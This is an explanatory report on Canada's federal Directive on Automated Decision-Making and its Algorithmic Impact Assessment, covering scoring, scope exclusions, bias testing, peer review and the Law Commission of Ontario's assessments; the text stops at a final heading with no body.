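# The Law Commission of Ontario's analysis of Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making

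## What are the federal Directive and its Algorithmic Impact Assessment?

The Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets binding rules for Canadian federal departments that use automated systems to make, or help officials make, decisions about people. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees the management of the federal government, brought it into effect in April 2019. Under the Directive, departments complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA) for each system. The resulting score determines the system's impact level, from I to IV, and therefore how many safeguards the department must put in place. The Law Commission of Ontario (LCO), a provincial law reform agency, has repeatedly assessed the Directive and the AIA since 2021 as a possible model for regulating AI in government.

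### A rule that binds officials

A Treasury Board directive "sets mandatory requirements" for how federal organisations operate, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS), the body of officials that maintains the Directive and the AIA. It is neither a statute nor a regulation, and the Treasury Board can issue and amend it without a vote in Parliament. Under the Directive, the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program that uses the system, or another person named by the head of the department, is responsible for meeting the requirements, and the Treasury Board decides the consequences of a breach.

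The Directive applies to about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, though certain bodies and systems fall outside it. It does not apply to provinces, cities or private companies, so an Ontario ministry could run the same software as a federal department without having to complete a federal AIA.

The Directive covers automated decision systems that make or help make administrative decisions. An automated decision system is any technology that assists or replaces the judgement of human decision-makers, including hand-written rules and neural networks. An administrative decision is one that an authorised official makes under legal powers and that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Examples include granting a benefit, admitting a traveller to Canada, hiring a public servant and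 approving a drug for sale. A department must comply even when an officer signs the final decision, if the system gave that officer a score, summary or recommendation.

The objective in AGORA's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)*, an archived copy of the text as amended in 2023, is to reduce risks to clients, federal institutions and Canadian society, and to produce decisions that are more efficient, accurate, consistent and interpretable. The drafters thus assumed that departments would automate, and set conditions for doing it. They took those conditions from administrative law, which governs how officials make decisions. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* lists its core principles as transparency, accountability, legality and procedural fairness. In Canadian law, the more a decision matters to a person, the more procedural fairness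 the government owes them, and the Directive's four impact levels follow the same logic.

### From questionnaire to launch

A department completes the AIA twice, first at the start of the design phase, when the project can still change. The resulting impact level determines which safeguards the project team builds. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the official page on the questionnaire as it stood in May 2026, advises departments to use a team with mixed expertise and to involve their privacy officers and diversity specialists. Lawyers are involved earlier, at the concept stage, before the department builds or buys anything.

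The department completes the second AIA shortly before launch to check that the answers match the system it built, which may differ from the one it planned. It must then publish the final results in English and French on the Open Government Portal, the federal site for public data, before the system goes into production. A pilot counts as production if its outputs contribute to decisions about real clients.

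After launch, the department must monitor the system's outcomes and update the AIA on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. TBS lets the department set the schedule, but suggests more frequent reviews if a system affects many people or is rated Level III or IV. The impact level can change only through a new AIA, so putting the required safeguards in place does not lower it.

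The department answers the questions about its own system at every stage, while TBS helps with interpretation and oversees compliance.

### Duties for every system, and duties that rise with the level

Some duties apply whatever a system's score. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in its 2023 wording, requires every department to test its data and model for unintended bias before launch, and to check that the data are relevant, accurate and up to date. Departments must also assess security risks, consult their lawyers, tell people how they can challenge a decision, and publish information on how effective and efficient the system is. If a company owns the software, the government must keep the right to examine and test it for an audit, an investigation or a court case, and to authorise outsiders to do so.

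Other duties grow with the impact level. This is how the 2023 text scaled the main ones:

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical effects of the decision | Reversible and brief | Likely reversible, short-term | Hard to reverse, ongoing | Irreversible, perpetual |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice before the decision | None | Plain-language notice on every service channel | The same, plus published documentation about the system | As for Level III |
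| Human involvement | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
| Staff training | None | Documentation on the system | Documentation and a course | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

In peer review under the Directive, outside experts examine the system before launch, and the department publishes their review or a plain summary. The experts may be academics, contractors or researchers from non-governmental organisations. At Levels II and III, they may also come from any level of government, but at Level IV, government reviewers must come from one of three federal bodies with technical staff, such as Statistics Canada. A department can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

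Departments must explain decisions at all four levels, but the type of explanation differs. For a Level I system, the department need only publish a general explanation of how common results are reached. At higher levels, it must give the individual client a plain-language explanation with every decision that denies a benefit or service or involves a regulatory action. An individual explanation matters to someone who wants to appeal, because a general description of the system may not show what went wrong in their case.

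The requirements in the table change most between Levels II and III. At Levels I and II, a system may issue decisions without a person directly involved and launch without a senior official's approval. From Level III up, both are required. A few points on the questionnaire can therefore determine whether a department's project must meet these requirements.

### How the score works

The AIA has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, up from 51 and 34 in the 2024 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*.

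The raw impact score is the sum of the points for answers to the risk questions, up to a maximum of 169. The points come from six areas. Data can contribute 55 points and impact 52, together nearly two-thirds of the maximum. The project's general profile can add 22, the system 17, the algorithm 15, and the type of decision 8. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) contains the wording of the questions as revised for the fourth review. For instance, a department has to state whether the algorithm is a trade secret, whether its workings are hard to explain, and whether the training data represent the people the program serves. Some questions require an estimate. For example, the department rates the possible effect on people's rights and freedoms as little to none, moderate, high or very high, and writes a justification.

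Answers to the mitigation questions add up to a separate mitigation score of up to 77 points. Consultation counts for up to 10 points, and the other 67 are for measures on data quality, procedural fairness and privacy, such as keeping an audit trail or completing a privacy assessment.

One rule connects the two totals:

- If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum (61.6 points of 77), current score = 0.85 × raw impact score.
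- If the mitigation score is lower than that, current score = raw impact score.

The current score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level. Level I runs from 0 to 25%, Level II from 26 to 50%, Level III from 51 to 75%, and Level IV from 76 to 100%. On today's questionnaire, the first three levels end at roughly 42, 84 and 127 points.

A department therefore gets the full deduction at 62 mitigation points and none at 61. For example, a hypothetical system with a raw impact score of 95 has 56% of the maximum, which places it at Level III, where a person must make the final decision. If the department also reaches 62 mitigation points, the current score drops to 80.75, or 48%. The system is then at Level II and, under the 2023 scale, may make the final decision without a person, even though the decision and its effect on people are the same. The rationale for the rule is that good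 safeguards reduce risk and departments should have a reason to adopt them. But a department that adopts enough other safeguards can lose the requirement for human judgement, which is one of the strongest on the list.

TBS also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer. This is cautious on mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. On risk questions, however, it means that a gap in the department's knowledge counts as low risk.

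### A published assessment

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning system in Employment Insurance, the federal benefit for people who have lost their jobs, give a real example of how a system is scored. The system helps manage the workload of recalculating claims, and puts active claims first. Officers still recalculate claims when a client asks about a file, and a separate branch reviews contentious issues.

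The department recorded a raw impact score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. The current score was also 30, so the mitigation score had not reached the 80% mark and the department received no deduction. The result was Level I. A deduction would have made no difference here, since it would only have brought the score down to 25.5, within the same level. (The department used an older version of the questionnaire, so its 30 points do not translate into a share of today's 169.)

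At Level I, the department did not have to get a peer review, notify clients, or complete a Gender-based Analysis Plus, the federal method for checking how a program affects people of different sexes, ages, abilities and backgrounds. That may seem light for a system that handles a benefit people live on, and the way the assessment is scored is probably part of the reason. In the current questionnaire, the type of decision is worth at most 8 points, and most of the remaining points depend on the data the system uses and on how serious, lasting and reversible the department judges its effects to be. A tool that sorts files can therefore score low even in a program where a wrong refusal would do serious harm.

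### The Law Commission of Ontario and the federal reviews

The LCO is Ontario's independent law reform agency. It studies areas of law and recommends changes, but it cannot bind any government. It was interested in what rules a government should set for its own use of AI, and the Directive was a working Canadian example. The LCO published its first assessment in April 2021 and had returned to the subject five times by October 2025.

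The Directive's early text called for a review every six months, but the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat did not keep to that schedule. Its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) lists three reviews up to 2023, whereas a six-month cycle would have produced about eight. The third review lengthened the interval to two years and let the government's chief information officer call for extra reviews in between, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023).

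| Date | Directive and AIA | LCO |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 | Directive takes effect, with compliance due by April 2020 | |
| 2020–21 | First review: transparency, quality assurance, clearer requirements | |
| April 2021 | | First assessment |
| 2021–22 | Second review: guidelines on interpreting the requirements | |
| November 2021 | | Second assessment |
| June 2022 | | Third assessment |
| 2022–23 | Third review: wider scope, stronger transparency and quality assurance, new AIA questions | |
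| April 2023 | Third review's amendments take effect; review interval goes from six months to two years | |
| March 2024 | | Fourth assessment |
| Summer 2024 | Fourth review begins | |
| Autumn 2024 | TBS puts proposals out for consultation, open until 8 January 2025 | |
| November 2024 | | Fifth assessment |
| June 2025 | TBS publishes the fourth review's amendments | |
| October 2025 | | Sixth assessment |

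The order of these dates is not evidence that the LCO influenced the amendments. TBS also consulted public institutions, academics and civil society groups, so an amendment that matches an earlier LCO recommendation may have had another origin.

### The version in force

The third review's amendments took effect on 25 April 2023. New systems had six months to comply with the new measures, and existing systems had a year. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (TBS) planned to publish the fourth review's changes in late spring 2025, according to the timetable in its *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*. That October, TBS director Macdonald (2025) reported in *Responsible AI in the Canadian Federal public service* that the review was complete and the updates had been published in June. The slides give no separate effective date, so June 2025 is only the likely start date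 for the new duties.

The June 2025 text appears to be in force in December 2026. The May 2026 TBS page on the AIA matches this version, not the 2023 one. Departments must now approve their AIA when they review and update it, a step TBS had proposed in the fourth review, and the page refers to two reporting duties where the 2023 text had one. In June 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the minister, still stressed compliance with the Directive in new AI pilots. On a two-year cycle, the next amendments would not be due before 2027.

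Responsibility for the Directive could move before then. The federal government is setting up an agency, Digital Transformation Canada, which will take over "selected functions" from TBS, according to the official description quoted in October in *Implementing AI in Government* (Governance Matters, 2026). The description does not specify whether these functions include the Directive and the AIA.

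## Which government systems does the Directive leave out?

A department has to complete an AIA only for systems within the Directive's scope, which was narrow in 2021. *Regulating AI* (Thomas, Chochla and Lindsay, 2021), the LCO's first assessment, listed the systems and institutions outside that scope. The list appeared again that November, with a few changes, in *Comparing European and Canadian AI Regulation* (2021), a joint paper by the LCO and a research chair at the University of Ottawa.

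### Who could lift each exclusion

Most of the exclusions came from the Treasury Board's own wording, so the Board could remove them by amending the Directive. The 2021 text covered systems "used to recommend or make an administrative decision about a client". It therefore did not cover a model that helped officials design a policy, however many people the policy affected. Thomas and colleagues quoted a warning from the law professor Teresa Scassa that many government actions can affect people's lives without formally counting as decisions. The system also had to provide an external service, meaning one for clients outside the federal government, so the Directive did not cover software that ranked public servants for promotion.

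Other clauses exempted national security systems and systems from before April 2020. The Auditor General, the Chief Electoral Officer, the Privacy Commissioner and several other officers who report to Parliament were also exempt. Some agencies and Crown corporations (government-owned companies) could sign an agreement to adopt the requirements, but did not have to. The Auditor General's exemption is easier to defend than some of the others, because the Auditor General examines how the government manages its affairs and could reasonably object to taking instructions from the Treasury Board.

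Parliament created other exclusions by statute, and TBS cannot undo those by rewriting the Directive. According to the Government of Canada's guide on scope, the Canada Revenue Agency and Invest in Canada, which promotes foreign investment, are outside the Directive because of the laws that govern them. The Canadian Armed Forces are outside because they are not a "department" under the Financial Administration Act, although National Defence is one. The revenue agency is probably the most important exclusion. It deals with most adults in the country, and a tool that selects tax returns for audit would raise the same fairness concerns as one that selects benefit claims.

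The largest exclusion follows from Canada's constitution, which divides powers between the federal government and the provinces. The Directive does not cover provincial ministries, cities, school boards, child welfare agencies, hospitals or most police services. The LCO called this gap "alarming" and estimated that hundreds or even thousands of public institutions could use high-impact AI without any dedicated rules. This is a fair criticism of Canadian regulation as a whole, but less so of the Directive, since no federal amendment could close the gap. The LCO therefore urged provinces and cities to write their own rules with the Directive as a starting point, and Ontario passed a statute in 2024.

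### Older systems, and an error in the LCO's reading

The LCO misread the exclusion for older systems. It wrote that the Directive covered only systems in production when it took effect. That would have left out every later system, which is nearly the reverse of the actual rule. In the 2021 text, the words "in production" distinguish systems in use from systems in test environments. A different clause limits the Directive to systems that a department developed or procured after 1 April 2020.

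In its November paper, the Law Commission of Ontario quoted both clauses and corrected most of the error. It now said that the Directive excludes systems that were in production before it took effect. This is still slightly off, because the cut-off depends on when a department developed or bought a system, not when it began using it. For example, the November wording suggests that the Directive covers software a department bought in February 2020 and launched that summer, but the Directive's own text excludes it.

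In the Directive's early years, three TBS officials, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, counted only five AIAs published since April 2019. Their consultation report, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, gave the cut-off as one reason for the low number, along with the pandemic and the possibility that many institutions had not heard of the Directive.

The exclusion should cover fewer systems as departments replace or upgrade their software. Under the Government of Canada's guide, an old system counts as new if the department significantly modifies it, for instance by improving its analytical capabilities or using it on a different group of clients. Routine maintenance, security patches and minor retraining do not count as significant changes, so an old system that nobody upgrades can stay outside the Directive indefinitely.

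### Seven things a system can do

For systems that pass the tests on date and institution, the harder problem is how much a system must contribute before it counts as part of a decision. Federal representatives gave the LCO a list to help developers and officials judge this. It runs from tools that merely digitise an official's workflow to tools that replace the official. A system may:

1. present relevant information to the decision-maker;
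2. alert the decision-maker to unusual conditions;
3. present information from other sources, known as data matching;
4. produce an assessment, such as a score, prediction or classification;
5. recommend one or more options;
6. make a partial or intermediate decision;
7. make the final decision.

Thomas and colleagues thought that steps 5 to 7 clearly belonged in any definition of a decision, and that steps 1 and 2 might not. They insisted on including steps 3 and 4 because some of the world's most controversial systems only match data or produce scores. Their examples included SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting fraud, PredPol, which predicts where crime will occur, and a tool that a Pennsylvania county uses to screen reports of child abuse. Such systems can do harm without recommending anything, because an officer with a long queue of files may simply act on a high score. Bitar and colleagues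 described this risk as automation bias, the tendency to treat a system's output as objective or neutral, and warned that it can undermine human review.

The TBS officials also agreed that the wording was a problem. They wrote that "recommend" seemed to set a high bar and had led people to conclude that systems with a smaller part in a decision were exempt. The Directive had been meant to cover any system that could influence the process, even one that only recognised text in a client's documents. They proposed replacing "recommend" with "support", but the amended text of 2023 instead covers any system used to make an administrative decision "or a related assessment about a client". Under the Government of Canada's guide, data matching is now in scope, along with scores and summaries. Federal guidance therefore includes more of the systems on the list than the LCO had asked for.

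A hypothetical fraud tool gives every benefit claim a score from 0 to 100, and an officer looks at the score and decides whether to investigate. Under the 2021 wording, a department could have argued that the tool needed no Algorithmic Impact Assessment because a score alone is not a recommendation. It could not argue this today, because the guide's in-scope examples include estimating the probability that a transaction is fraudulent, and its examples of administrative decisions include launching an investigation into someone's conduct. But the same tool would be outside the Directive if the Canada Revenue Agency or a provincial welfare office ran it, or if a federal department had bought it in 2019 and left it unchanged.

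It is less clear whether the Directive covers a police facial recognition search. An officer uploads a picture of an unknown suspect, and the software compares it with a database of photographs and returns the closest matches. This combines steps 3 and 4, so the search should count based on the list alone. However, the Directive's application also depends on who uses the system and for what kind of decision. The Directive does not apply if the officer works for the Toronto police. The division of powers does not exclude a search by the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, the federal force, but the search must still contribute to an administrative decision about a client. The guide includes facial recognition that singles people out for additional scrutiny, which would fit a border checkpoint well, but it has no example from a criminal investigation. A suspect also does not fit easily within the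 Treasury Board's definition of clients as people who use government services or are served by them.

### Police and courts

The LCO was most concerned that the Directive omits criminal justice, because automated tools can influence whether the police investigate someone, whether a court grants bail and how long a sentence lasts. Thomas and colleagues pointed to the United States, where reformers had welcomed risk scores for defendants as a remedy for racist court decisions. Within a few years, many had turned against the scores because of racial bias, poor data and a lack of transparency. American authorities had introduced these systems before they had comprehensive rules for them, and the LCO feared that Canada would do the same. Police in Toronto, Calgary, Edmonton and Ottawa were already using facial recognition in 2021, as were five regional forces in Ontario.

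The LCO inferred from the Directive's focus on administrative decisions that it "may not apply" in criminal proceedings. If so, the federal government could adopt predictive policing, or risk scores for bail and sentencing, without completing an AIA. Elsewhere in the November paper, the LCO stated without qualification that the Directive does not cover systems in the federal criminal justice system. The cautious version is better supported, because officials, not judges, decide how to classify federal prisoners and whether to grant parole. Thomas and colleagues themselves listed tools for both decisions under civil and administrative justice. A federal tool of this kind would probably fall within the Directive.

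Bail and sentencing are different because judges make those decisions, and a department cannot take responsibility for them. Extending the Directive to the tools that judges see would require an impact assessment and a peer review, but it would not give defendants a way to challenge a risk score in court. The LCO recognised this and wrote that AI in criminal justice also needs changes to the law of evidence and criminal procedure.

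The European Commission, the executive of the European Union, had taken another approach in April 2021. Its proposal for an AI law, which the EU adopted with changes in 2024, named certain police and court uses as high-risk in advance. The police uses on the list included tools that:

- estimate a person's risk of offending, reoffending or becoming a victim;
- predict crimes from profiles of people or from their past behaviour;
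- work as lie detectors or read emotions;
- assess the reliability of evidence;
- search large data sets for hidden patterns or relationships.

The list covered court tools that help judges research and interpret the facts and the law. The proposal also banned the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions for finding missing children, preventing imminent terrorist attacks and tracing people suspected of serious crimes. The Law Commission of Ontario noted that the last exception was broader than it looked because it applied to 32 crimes, including fraud and corruption.

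Under the European Commission's proposal, a system on the list was high-risk because of its use, and its provider had to meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight before selling it. Under the Directive, the risk level depends on how the department answers the questionnaire, so a police tool, even if the Directive covered it, could in principle be rated Level II. A list fixed in advance removes that discretion but has to be kept up to date, and the Commission planned to review its list every year. The European proposal was not stricter in every respect, since it exempted military systems and excused some crime-detection tools from the duty to tell people they were dealing with AI.

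### What the reviews changed

The clearest change to the Directive's scope came from the third review, which recommended including internal services. Bitar and colleagues cited media reports about a campaign to recruit more diverse executives to the federal public service, which used automated systems to shortlist candidates from behavioural assessments and match them with vacancies. The Directive had not applied to these systems. The report also cited Amazon's experimental hiring tool, which favoured men because most of the résumés in its training data came from men. The 2023 text removed the restriction to external services, and the guide now lists résumé-screening tools as in scope. Services that one department provides to another, such as email and data centres, mostly remain outside the scope because they do not involve decisions about individual people.

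There is little evidence that the LCO caused this change, although it had identified the limit to external services well before, in April 2021. Bitar and colleagues attributed the concerns about scope to "various groups including ministers' offices, academics, and journalists", and did not name the LCO in that passage. The groups may have included others, and the LCO was in contact with federal representatives by April 2021. But in the one exchange on scope that the LCO described, those representatives gave information to the LCO, in the form of the seven-step list. The review's priorities were also closer to the news about hiring than to the LCO's concerns, since its proposals on scope did not extend to criminal justice.

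The fourth review proposed smaller changes. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) shows them alongside the 2023 wording. The guide on scope, which dates from June 2025 like the final amendments, is the clearest official account of how the current Directive applies, but it does not replace the Directive.

| Type of system or institution | 2023 text | Proposal, November 2024 | Guide, June 2025 |
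|---|---|---|---|
| Non-administrative decisions | Out | Out | Out, but departments should consider complying |
| Scores and data matching | In, as a "related assessment" | In | In, with examples |
| Internal services | In, if the decision is about a client | Same | In, including hiring |
| National security systems | Out, under the parent policy | Same | Out, but departments should comply where they safely can |
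| Systems from before April 2020 | Out | Out | Out, unless significantly modified |
| Tests and research | Test environments out | Test environments and pure research out | Same as the proposal |
| Officers of Parliament | Seven offices exempt by name | Names removed | No specific mention |
| Agencies outside the Directive | May sign an agreement to comply | Agreements removed, compliance "encouraged" | Revenue agency and Invest in Canada out by statute |
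| Criminal investigations and trials | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Provinces, cities and their police | Out | Out | Out |

Removing the names of the seven offices would not automatically bring them under the Directive, which would still apply only to institutions under its parent policy, the Policy on Service and Digital. Other laws could also still exclude them. For agencies that may opt in, the proposal is arguably a step back, because an agency can ignore encouragement, whereas signing an agreement commits it.

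The guide recommends more than the Directive requires for national security systems. Departments that use these systems for administrative decisions should meet every requirement that would not harm national security, and can sometimes publish an AIA as well. This is sensible, because a department can test a system for bias without revealing how it works. But a department can reject this advice without breaching the Directive.

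The guide also describes two limits that the LCO did not list. First, the Directive does not cover software that applies a fixed legal rule without any judgement, such as refusing applicants under 18 when a regulation sets that age. But many legal rules need interpretation before a programmer can turn them into code, and the department makes the first judgement about whether its system is excluded. Second, a department can seek an exception from some requirements for a system that the Directive does cover. It may explain why it cannot meet a requirement to the government's Enterprise Architecture Review Board, once the responsible assistant deputy minister and the department's chief information officer have approved the request.

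## Are the rules on risk, bias and disclosure strong enough?

The LCO thought the Directive was a good start for the systems within its scope. Thomas and colleagues called it "sophisticated and proactive" compared with many foreign alternatives, and agreed with Access Now, an international digital rights group, that it was "pioneering". They also found gaps in what departments had to assess and disclose. TBS has since closed some of these gaps and narrowed others, but the department that wants to use a system still makes most of the judgements.

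### Why the LCO liked the design

The LCO preferred the Directive's four impact levels to the two categories in the European Commission's 2020 white paper, which proposed new binding requirements only for high-risk uses of AI. Under the Commission's plan, a tool that sorts benefit claims for officers falls into the same category as either the most dangerous systems or spam filters. The Directive can place it at Level II, which requires a peer review and a public notice but not the Treasury Board's approval.

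The LCO's list of what a full regime needs starts with baseline duties for every system, whatever its risk. The Directive has several, including bias testing and legal advice. They are useful partly because a department that underrates its own system's risk still has to test it for bias.

The LCO also approved of making the AIA mandatory and public. Thomas and colleagues considered ethical guidelines too vague to prevent harm and too dependent on voluntary compliance. They contrasted rules that protect rights with President Trump's 2019 executive order on AI, which directed agencies to avoid a precautionary approach.

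Teresa Scassa, a law professor whom the LCO quoted on the Directive's scope, has described the Directive as procedural fairness built into the design of a system. Courts normally examine fairness after someone has challenged a decision. The Directive requires a department to plan the notice, the explanation and the role of its officers while it is building the system. This suits automation, because a design flaw can affect every case the system handles, and few people will go to court over one refused claim. But procedural fairness is mainly about how officials reach a decision, and a careful procedure can still produce discriminatory results.

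### Human rights

The LCO wanted the rules to explicitly require compliance with the Charter and human rights legislation. The Directive's preamble instead commits the government to the principles of administrative law, and the main list of duties in the 2023 text does not mention the Charter or human rights law. The closest addition in the 2023 amendments was a duty to complete a Gender-based Analysis Plus at Level II and above.

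The Charter binds federal departments despite the omission, and they must consult their lawyers at the concept stage. However, a general duty to take legal advice does not ensure that anyone checks whether a system refuses disabled applicants more often than others.

In the fourth review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed that departments test systems before launch for anything that could "infringe human rights and freedoms", and afterwards monitor whether outcomes comply with human rights obligations. Departments would also have to record complaints, unexpected effects and cases where an officer overrode the system, and use these records to correct problems. The 2023 text already required departments to monitor outcomes on a schedule, but it did not mention human rights or require these records. The records could help departments find problems that pre-launch tests miss,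 since some kinds of discrimination only become visible once a system has handled many cases.

Osler's *Human rights*, a law firm's guide, dates the final text to 24 June 2025. That text is not identical to the proposal. For example, the duty to consult lawyers was subsection 6.3.10 in both the 2023 text and the proposal but is 6.3.12 on the current TBS page about the AIA, so the human rights wording may have changed too. The evidence for the questionnaire is firmer. Departments now have to consider how the algorithm uses protected characteristics and how well the system performs for clients with different identities.

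TBS also proposed a list of unacceptable uses, to go into a separate Treasury Board directive. Its examples included:

- scoring people's social behaviour in ways that affect their ability to function in society;
- inferring someone's race, religion or disability from biometric data;
- using inferred emotions to judge someone's skills, or to make a decision without human oversight;
- taking police action against someone based only on a predicted probability of crime.

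This would fill a gap in the four levels, because even a Level IV system can go ahead if the Treasury Board approves it. But the draft also said that the government should not use AI that "could negatively impact individuals' human rights". Almost any system that helps refuse benefits could do that, so the specific examples would probably be easier to apply than the general principle.

### The 2024 human rights assessment

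In November 2024, the LCO and the Ontario Human Rights Commission issued their own voluntary questionnaire for public and private organisations, the *Human Rights AI Impact Assessment*. In the first part, an organisation describes the purpose of its AI system, decides whether the system poses a high risk to human rights, and examines whether it treats people differently on grounds such as race, age or disability. If it does, the organisation has to consider whether the law permits the difference and whether the system accommodates people's needs. The second part covers ways to reduce the risks, including consultation, disclosure, data quality and testing.

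The LCO's tool differs from the AIA mainly in treating discrimination as a legal question that the organisation has to answer separately. In the AIA, a department's rating of the effect on rights is only one part of a total score that also covers privacy, economic interests and the environment.

Suppose a benefits tool flags applicants with irregular work histories for extra checks. A department could rate the effect on their rights as moderate, add the points and investigate no further. Under the joint assessment, it would have to find out whether the tool flags people with disabilities more often, since they may have had to stop work for treatment. If it does, the department would need a legal justification for the difference, even if the total score was moderate.

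The fourth review came closer to this approach by proposing to ask whether any of a system's variables could be proxies for protected characteristics. The proposal probably did not come from the finished joint assessment, because that assessment and TBS's draft text both date from November 2024. The LCO's tool also has a practical weakness that the AIA does not, because no federal safeguard depends on its answers.

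### What the questionnaire left out

The LCO found gaps in the AIA's coverage of five subjects. The current version deals with all of them, at least to some extent:

| Gap the LCO found | What departments now describe | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Reasons for automating, expected benefits, performance targets | A poor reason does not stop the project |
| Rights | Effects on rights, equality, dignity and privacy | The department rates its own system |
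| Appeals | The recourse process | A description does not show that the process works |
| Data practice | Personal information, data quality, measures against bias | The answers cover processes more than results |
| Public participation | Whom the department consulted, when, and what concerns they raised | Consultation earns points but is not compulsory |

The questions about purpose came from the third review. Bitar and colleagues had found that the Directive did not properly address whether there was a good reason to automate, or whether a department would keep a system within limits based on users' needs. The fourth review proposed going further by asking whether the system's effectiveness in meeting clients' needs exceeds its potential harms. A department that has already paid for a system is unlikely to answer no, but critics could dispute its answer if it were published.

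Public participation is the weakest part of the new questionnaire. A federal department can still design and launch a system without consulting anyone it will affect, and would lose at most 10 mitigation points. Thomas and colleagues called public participation the starting point for both regulating and developing AI. They argued that Indigenous, racialised and other marginalised communities may be better placed than academics or regulators to identify some of the risks. As a warning, they cited a New York City task force on automated decisions, whose report was heavily criticised by community advocates who felt shut out.

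### Testing for bias

Before 2023, the Directive required departments to test a system's data for bias but not the model built from the data. Bitar and colleagues identified this gap, and the 2023 text requires tests of both. The change matters because a model can be unfair even when its data are accurate. For example, a department might train a model on complete records of past investigations to predict which claimants will commit fraud. If officers used to investigate one group more often, they will have found more fraud in that group, and the model may learn to direct officers to that group again.

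The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also added a requirement in 2023 that departments keep data traceable and control how they collect, use, retain and dispose of it. This partly meets the LCO's call for data standards.

The rule on testing is still loose. It requires departments to develop "processes" for tests, but does not specify which measure of fairness to use, how large a difference between groups is acceptable, or whether to publish the results. A single threshold for all programs would probably be a mistake, because an error in a passport check affects people differently from an error in a grant application. The case for publishing the results is stronger, because without them an outsider can learn that a department tested its system but not whether it found a problem.

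### Explanations and notice

The LCO criticised the Directive for promising people a "meaningful explanation" of decisions without defining the term. Bitar and colleagues made the same criticism and also distinguished explainability from interpretability. A technique may make a neural network's score explainable by approximating how the network produced it, but the result helps a client only if someone can put it in terms the client understands.

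The third review recommended that an explanation cover the system's role in the decision, the training data and client data, how the system processed them, and its output. The 2023 text lists required elements and adds that explanations must tell clients about relevant ways to challenge the decision. It still does not define "meaningful", but the list is more useful than a definition alone would have been, because a client can now point to a missing element.

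The LCO overstated the Directive's requirement for advance notice when it said that notice is required at every impact level. Bitar and colleagues, describing the rules before the 2023 amendments, say the duty begins at Level II. The 2023 text also requires no notice at Level I. The LCO may have relied on the general clause about notice, which seems to apply to every level if read without the appendix that sets out the duty for each one.

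The mistake hides a weakness in the rules. At Level I, the department must publish its Algorithmic Impact Assessment and a general explanation of common results, but the people affected have no particular reason to look for either. A short notice on an application form would be easy to add and could reasonably be a minimum requirement.

### Who reviews the system?

The LCO objected that peer review could take place entirely inside government. The third review of the Directive did not change this, but it improved the process in other ways. Before 2023, the Directive did not require departments to publish anything about a completed peer review or specify when the review should happen. Departments must now publish the full review or a plain-language summary before the system goes into production. The 2023 text also requires them to release the AIA before production, the timing of which had depended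 largely on ad hoc guidance.

At Levels II and III, one qualified federal official is still enough for peer review. Bitar and colleagues defended peer review as a guard against conflicts of interest because it draws on outside expertise. An official from another department is independent of the project team, but both work for a government that has an interest in the system's success. At Level IV, the department must consult "at least two of the following experts", but it is unclear whether both can come from the federal bodies listed.

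The fourth review proposed that peer reviewers examine the AIA and its supporting documents as well as the system. This would be valuable because an error in the AIA can lower the system's impact level and therefore weaken every other safeguard. However, Level I systems need no peer review, so a system wrongly scored at Level I would not get this check.

### The federal AI register

Thomas and colleagues recommended mandatory AI registers because Canada had no central list of government systems in 2021. People often learned about these systems from freedom of information requests, the press or procurement websites. The government published its first federal register on 28 November 2025. It lists more than 400 systems from 42 institutions, ranging from early research to tools in full use, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in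 federal government* (2025). It leaves out AI embedded in low-risk commercial products, such as spell checkers.

The register closely matches the LCO's recommendation, but the announcement presents it as part of the government's AI strategy and as a way to reduce duplication between departments. According to the OECD, officials compiled this early version from existing records, including AIAs, access to information requests and answers to questions in Parliament. TBS planned public consultations in 2026 to improve the register.

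Few countries require this much disclosure. Only 18% of countries in the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) require disclosure of government AI systems, the lowest result for any indicator in the index.

In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) studied all 409 entries. They found that 86% of the systems were for internal use, 44% were in development and 39% were in production. About a fifth used personal information, and almost a quarter of the entries did not specify the data used. The entries generally describe what a tool does and how it saves time, but they rarely explain how officers learn to use it, when officers can disregard it or how it might fail. For example, the entry for a system that checks identity documents for social insurance numbers mentions "certain criteria" but does not make the system's limits clear.

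Das and colleagues conclude that the register makes systems visible but doesn't give people a way to contest decisions. They interpreted the register's entries and did not study how officials use the tools, so a department may have good training that it did not mention. An inventory also cannot replace an impact assessment. But none of the fields they list gives a system's impact level or explains how to appeal a decision, and adding both would make the register far more useful to someone whose application was refused.

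The register includes some systems that the Directive doesn't cover, such as a fraud detection system at the Canada Revenue Agency, which does not have to complete AIAs. It may also omit some that the Directive does cover, because a benefits program that runs on hand-written rules can be an automated decision system without counting as AI.

In the fourth review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also proposed removing the duty to release custom source code that the government owns. Its reason was that no other federal software still had this requirement. Few clients would read the code, but researchers could have used it to check how a department described its system.

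### How many assessments, and how good?

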